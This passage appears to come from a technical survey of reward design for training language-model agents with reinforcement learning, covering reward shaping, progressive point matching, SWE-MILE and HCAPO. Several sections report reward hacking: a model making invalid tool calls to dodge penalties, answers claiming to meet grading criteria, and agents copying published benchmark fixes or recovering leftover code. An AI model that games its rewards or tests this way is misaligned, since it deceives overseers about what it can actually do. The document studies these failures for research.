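*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an earlier case in which Cursor repaired the reward. The team was training Composer on sessions with real users and at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided the negative reward. A hint showing the correct format would have addressed ignorance of the tool rather than this incentive. The team instead removed the incentive by counting invalid calls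 as negative examples.

Some kinds of guidance can make reward hacking worse. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on science questions, where a judge model grades each answer against a list of criteria. One model first imitated answers that a teacher had written to satisfy the criteria. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 75.2% of its answers contained phrases such as claims that they met the requirements, compared with 1.7% for a model prepared by on-policy distillation. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such claims, the first model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second model's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

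On-policy distillation also has risks. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher can give high scores to pathological answers. These answers were rare before training, but distillation made them more common.

Test scores can hide the problem as well. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a later audit at Cursor of agents that looked up published fixes for the bugs in a benchmark. When Cursor blocked access to those fixes, Composer 2.5's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop of any model in the audit. The audit doesn't show whether this habit came from training. Poolside, another AI company, describes a similar discovery in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, made after one of its models suddenly jumped to the top of a leaderboard. Engineers removed the leftover project history that contained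 the solutions, then found several other kinds of reward hacking, some of which they could not stop by repairing the benchmark alone.

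## Progressive point matching and SWE-MILE: rewards along the way

Hints, expert openings and teachers all change what a model reads or imitates during training. A trainer can instead leave the agent's context unchanged and give partial reward for each stage an attempt completes. The agent then doesn't train with hints that would be missing at deployment, because the reference solution affects only its score. However, it may learn to collect the extra rewards without finishing the task.

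### Extra rewards that cancel out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add rewards to a task without changing which behaviour is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that estimates how close the state is to the goal. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is 1 if later rewards count in full.

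Suppose a repair takes three steps and $\gamma = 1$. The potential is 0 at the start, 0.4 once the agent has opened the right file, 0.7 once it has written a patch, and 0 again when the attempt ends. The extra rewards are +0.4, +0.3 and −0.7, which add up to zero because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. They add up to zero on any other path too, however many files the agent opens. An attempt's total reward is still 1 for success and 0 for failure, so shaping doesn't change how any two policies rank, and therefore doesn't change which policy is best.

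This guarantee is also a drawback for an agent that never succeeds. If all eight attempts at a task fail, their totals are all still zero, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. Progressive point matching and SWE-MILE therefore let a failed attempt keep its final potential. A failed attempt that ended at 0.7 now scores higher than one that ended at 0.4, but the 1999 guarantee no longer applies.

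### Progressive point matching

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) reward a model for reaching the intermediate results in a reference solution, which they call reasoning points. Each point contains everything the rest of the solution needs from the earlier work. Two attempts that prove a lemma in different ways reach the same point, because later steps use only the lemma.

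A language model extracts the points from one reference solution per task and lists which points depend on which. During training, the method divides each attempt into segments, and a second language model counts the points reached by the end of each one. If $\phi(s)$ is that count, a segment earns

$$\hat r_t = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$$

One training problem is to find the number of adult animals in a fictional forest. Its reference solution has four points: there are 4 eagles in a neighbouring region, there are 8 eagles in the forest, the forest's total is therefore 8, and the answer is in the required format. An attempt that finds the 4 eagles but then adds incorrectly earns one of the four points.

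A model may also find the answer by another route and skip some of these points. Under a rule that Fu and colleagues call shortcutting, reaching a point also counts as reaching everything it depends on, so a correct final answer earns full marks whatever route the model took. Without this rule, a failed attempt that followed the reference closely could score higher than a successful attempt that took a different route.

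The choice of points determines how closely the model has to follow the reference solution. The method would be close to imitation if every token of the reference were a point, and it would be ordinary training on the end-of-task reward if the final answer were the only point.

### How the signal depends on task length

Fu and colleagues also prove how quickly the training signal weakens as tasks get longer. They measure the signal-to-noise ratio of an update, which is its average divided by its standard deviation across attempts. Averaging $N$ attempts multiplies this ratio by $\sqrt N$, so the number of attempts needed to reach a given level is proportional to the inverse square of the ratio for a single attempt.

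The theorem assumes that a task has $n$ points, that the agent works on one point per turn, and that it reaches each point with the same probability $p$ if it has reached all the earlier ones. These chances are independent, and what the agent writes in a turn affects only that turn's point. The last column below applies the formulas with $p = 0.9$.

| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio grows or shrinks as | Attempts needed when a task goes from 50 to 100 points |
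|---|---|---|
| End of task only | $p^{n/2}$ | 194 times as many |
| Share of points reached, same credit for every turn | $n^{-1/2}$ | twice as many |
| Each point credited to its own turn, points in a strict sequence | constant | the same |
| Each point credited to its own turn, points independent | $n^{1/2}$ | half as many |

In a strict sequence, most of the signal comes from the early points, because the agent rarely reaches the late ones. The ratio for turn-by-turn credit can also fall to $n^{-1/2}$ if many points all depend on one rare breakthrough.

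To illustrate the problem with end-of-task rewards, Fu and colleagues describe a simulated task that took more than 12 million samples to produce a single success. By the same calculation as for the 100-step repair, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed about that rarely on a task of about 318 steps.

They then tested the method on generated arithmetic problems that require 8, 16 or 24 operations, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model and the same number of training tokens for every method.

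| Training | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| End-of-task reward | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Reward for logically correct steps | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points, same credit for the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credited by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Crediting points by segment doubles the success rate on the longest problems but doesn't help on the short ones, where the model succeeds often enough to learn from the final answer.

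The method also helped on 382 competition problems that a four-billion-parameter model had failed 16 times each. Fu and colleagues trained the model with a limit of 4,000 tokens, then allowed it 16,000. It had never solved any of the problems within the shorter limit. After training, it solved 3.5% of them in one attempt and 14.8% within eight, compared with 0.4% and 2.3% for GRPO and 1.2% and 6.3% for POPE. About 95% of the attempts gave the model something to learn from, compared with about 0.2% under the end-of-task reward.

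The comparison is probably unfair to POPE, which normally adjusts the length of the opening to suit each problem. Fu and colleagues used only the first paragraph of each reference solution, even though they had selected problems that the model could sometimes solve after reading ten paragraphs.

On a broader set of maths problems, where the model already succeeded fairly often, the results were mixed. Point matching scored lower than GRPO on AIME 2025 (53.5% against 56.0%) but higher on HMMT 2025 (37.9% against 35.4%).

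### SWE-MILE: milestones in a software repair

Point matching needs a language model to recognise intermediate results in a maths solution, but a software project has tests that can measure progress directly. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses these tests to reward coding agents for two kinds of milestone.

The first is finding the right code. The relevant files come from the reference patch or from notes in the dataset. Each file scores 0.2 when its path appears in the agent's search results and 1 when the agent reads its contents, and $\Phi^{\text{nav}}$ is the average over all relevant files. A file keeps its highest score, so reading it again doesn't raise the score.

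The second is progress on the tests:

$$\Phi^{\text{ver}} = p - 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[b>0] - 0.5\,b$$

Here $p$ is the share of the bug's failing tests that now pass, and $b$ is the share of previously passing tests that the agent has broken. The term $\mathbf{1}[b>0]$ is 1 if the agent has broken any test. The overall potential is $\Phi = 0.05\,\Phi^{\text{nav}} + 0.2\,\Phi^{\text{ver}}$.

In the dask bug, two tests fail and 471 pass. If the reference patch changes one file, a search that lists that file earns 0.01 and opening it earns another 0.04. Changing the block size from zero to one fixes one of the two failing tests, which earns 0.10. If the agent's next edit broke five of the 471 tests that passed at the start, the agent would lose about 0.02.

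A good edit often depends on an earlier search, so each step also gets part of the credit for later changes in potential:

$$C_t = \Delta\Phi_t + 0.2\sum_{u>t} 0.9^{\,u-t}\,\Delta\Phi_u$$

where $\Delta\Phi_t$ is the change in potential at step $t$. A search three steps before the 0.10 edit gets $0.2 \times 0.9^3 \times 0.10 \approx 0.015$. SWE-MILE adds $C_t$, along with a penalty for badly formatted output, to the ordinary advantage, which is the attempt's final reward minus the average reward of the other attempts.

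If one of 16 attempts succeeds, each step of a failed attempt starts from an advantage of −0.067. The half-right edit to the block size ends up at about +0.03, so the update makes it more likely even though the attempt failed. If half the attempts succeed, each step of a failed attempt starts from −0.53, and the same edit ends up well below zero.

Running the tests after every edit would normally slow training down. Cui and colleagues instead repeat the agent's edits in a second copy of the environment and run the tests there while the agent continues. In one training run, this added about two seconds to an average attempt, compared with the 327 seconds the model spent generating text. The copy must behave exactly like the original, which is realistic for a code repository.

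### SWE-MILE's results

Cui and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 1,952 bug-fixing tasks. Each score is an average over four attempts per task.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average turns on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 30.8% | 80 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 114 |
| SWE-MILE without milestones | 59.4% | 34.7% | 116 |
| SWE-MILE without test milestones | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96 |
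| SWE-MILE without file milestones | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 82 |

Comparing SWE-MILE with its own training procedure without milestones shows most clearly what they contribute. Milestones added 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, with most of the gain coming from the test milestones. The agent also needed about 30% fewer turns on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that it had learned to skip unhelpful actions. Cui and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint and don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

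These results provide little evidence about whether milestones help an agent reach its first success on a task. Milestones could distinguish between attempts in a group where all of them failed, but on bug-fixing tasks the researchers discarded such groups before training. The gain therefore comes from better credit assignment on tasks the agent could already solve at least occasionally.

The researchers were less strict about which groups of attempts they kept when training a larger model to write whole repositories from a specification. A group could stay in training as long as its attempts passed different numbers of tests and their pass rates weren't all close to zero or to 100%. An edit earned a reward of 0.1 for each additional test that passed, up to 0.3. On NL2Repo-Bench, a benchmark of 104 such tasks, the model's score rose from 25.7% to 33.1% with SWE-MILE and to 28.0% with GRPO.

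### HCAPO: dividing up the final reward

Some trainers have neither tests for intermediate stages nor a reference solution. They can still divide the final reward unequally among an agent's actions. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, do this with a method called HCAPO, in which the model reviews its own attempt. After a success, the model reads how the attempt ended and recalculates the probability of each action it took. An action that looks likely in hindsight gets more of the credit:

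$$Q_t = \rho_t\,R, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{h_t}{\bar h}$$

where $R$ is the final reward (discounted for earlier steps), $h_t$ is the action's probability in hindsight, averaged over its tokens, and $\bar h$ is the mean of $h_t$ over the attempt. If three actions have hindsight probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their shares are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 times the reward. HCAPO limits how far $\rho_t$ can move from 1, compares each $Q_t$ with the group's average, and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

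In theory, the divisor should be the probability of the same action without knowledge of the outcome. That probability is hard to calculate, so HCAPO divides by the attempt's average instead. As a result, a routine action that the model would have been sure of anyway can get extra credit.

With a seven-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success rate over GRPO from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld's household tasks and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop's shopping tasks. Successful shopping attempts can contain redundant clicks, and the average WebShop attempt shortened from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. Rescoring the actions took 8.3% of training time. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO scores from an earlier paper that used the same settings. That paper's method, GiGPO, compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts. It scored almost as well as HCAPO, with 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8%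 on WebShop.

HCAPO needs some successful attempts. When $R$ is zero, every $Q_t$ is zero too, so a good action in a failed attempt gets no more credit than a bad one, and a group where every attempt fails still has no effect. Point matching can learn from such a group because its rewards don't come from the final reward.

### What the theory says about end-of-task rewards

Several theoretical results show that an agent can learn almost as fast without a reward after every step as with one, provided that the training data covers the states that matter.

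Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study learning from a fixed collection of recorded attempts. They define coverage as

$$C = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy of interest takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $d^{\text{data}}(s,a)$ is how often the recorded attempts did. A low value of $C$ means good coverage. If each attempt comes with only its total reward, the learner can search for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals. Using these estimates to predict how well the policy would do gives an error of at most about

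$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

for tasks of $H$ steps and $N$ recorded attempts, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of possible reward functions and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The cost of having only totals is therefore a polynomial in the length of the task, not an exponential.

This is surprising because errors at different steps could cancel out and leave the total correct. But if many attempts pass through the same state, they combine different beginnings with different endings. The error in each beginning would then have to cancel the error in every ending, which is possible only if the error hardly varies from one beginning to another.

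The argument depends on measuring coverage one step at a time. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and what happens next doesn't depend on earlier choices. In the recorded attempts, each choice was random, while the policy of interest always takes the first option. The policy takes each action at most twice as often as it appears in the data, so $C = 2$. But it produces its full sequence of 20 choices about a million times as often.

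Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give a more exact comparison. They show that learning from totals is less efficient than learning from step-by-step rewards by one factor of $H$, and prove that no algorithm can avoid this. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent collecting its own attempts can also learn from totals with a polynomial number of attempts, under a similar condition on coverage.

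In other settings the gap is exponential. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the reward depends on $d$ features of the situation. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as $d^2$ with a reward after each step, but exponentially in $d$ with only the total reward. The difficulty here therefore comes from the form of the reward, not the length of the task.

A result by Ren and Xie is closer to software repair, where an agent usually earns a reward only if every stage succeeds. With this kind of final reward, a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ recorded attempts for a task with $H$ stages, even with good coverage. For 30 stages, that is about a billion attempts.

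The more encouraging results also apply poorly to language models. An agent's state normally includes its whole transcript, so two attempts rarely share a state. Jia and colleagues note that when the state contains the full history of tokens, coverage of single steps reduces to coverage of entire attempts.

For an agent that almost never succeeds, that coverage is very poor. In the 100-step example, about 0.6% of attempts succeed. A policy that always succeeds produces successful transcripts about 169 times as often, so $C$ is at least 169. At one success in 12 million attempts, $C$ is at least 12 million, and if the agent can never succeed, $C$ is infinite. The theory is therefore consistent with the difficulty seen in practice. End-of-task rewards can be enough for an agent that already reaches the important states, but they don't help an agent reach those states.

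Intermediate rewards can improve coverage gradually. Once the agent reliably reaches one point, more of its later attempts continue from there, and some reach the next point. An expert's opening improves coverage more directly by starting the agent further along.

### Collecting points without finishing

The main objection to intermediate rewards is that an agent may learn to collect them without completing the task. Fu and colleagues show that a perfectly trained model would not do this if some policy can always reach the goal. With shortcutting, an attempt gets the maximum score only by reaching the goal, so the policies that maximise points are the ones that always succeed.

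This does not cover policies that are still imperfect. Suppose a task has ten points. One policy always earns nine and never finishes, so it averages 9. Another finishes half the time and otherwise earns none, so it averages 5. Point matching ranks the first policy higher, whereas potential-based shaping would rank the second higher. Adding a ten-point reward for finishing the task reverses the point-matching order, because the first policy still averages 9 while the second now averages 10.

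Fu and colleagues did add the end-of-task reward in the arithmetic experiments, and it proved essential. On the 24-operation problems, the model's success rate was 19.1% with both rewards and 6.3% with points alone, hardly better than before training. They explain that the model learns from the final reward to format its answer and finish within the token limit.

The competition problems are evidence on the other side. There Fu and colleagues trained the model on points alone, with no separate end-of-task reward. It had no successes within 4,000 tokens at the start, yet it solved more problems when it later had 16,000. With a training limit of 8,000 tokens, enough for an occasional success, the model learned to guess an answer early and stop, and under shortcutting a correct guess earns every point. It still did about as well as the model trained with 4,000 tokens, scoring 3.9% on one attempt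 and 12.5% within eight.

The choice of what to reward also matters. In the arithmetic experiments, rewarding logically correct steps, whether or not they helped solve the problem, led to less than half the success rate of the end-of-task reward on the shortest problems. On the competition problems, the version that required the model to reach the points in the reference's order solved 0.04% on one attempt, fewer than the untrained model.

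Jia and colleagues prove that a trainer can safely use the advantage function of any policy as a step reward, but not its Q-function. The Q-function measures how good the situation is after an action, so an agent could collect the same reward repeatedly by staying in a promising state. The advantage function measures how much the action improved the situation, so it rewards progress instead of position. When actions have predictable results, using the advantage function as a reward is potential-based shaping, with the expected final reward as the potential.

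SWE-MILE follows the same principle, since an agent that breaks a test and then repairs it ends with the potential it started with. This protection is slightly weaker because each step also receives some credit for later steps. If one edit lowers the potential by 0.10 and the next restores it, the first gets −0.082 and the second +0.10, a net gain of 0.018. But the update still makes the harmful edit less likely, because its own credit is negative.

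The milestone rewards are also small. Cui and colleagues set the potential of a complete repair at 0.25, against 1 for final success, and Hu and colleagues used the same limit for partial progress. As the milestones' weight increased, performance rose and then fell, most sharply when test progress was weighted too heavily. Milestones based on tests also share the tests' weaknesses. An agent that recovers deleted code from leftover files would earn the milestone rewards as well as the final one.
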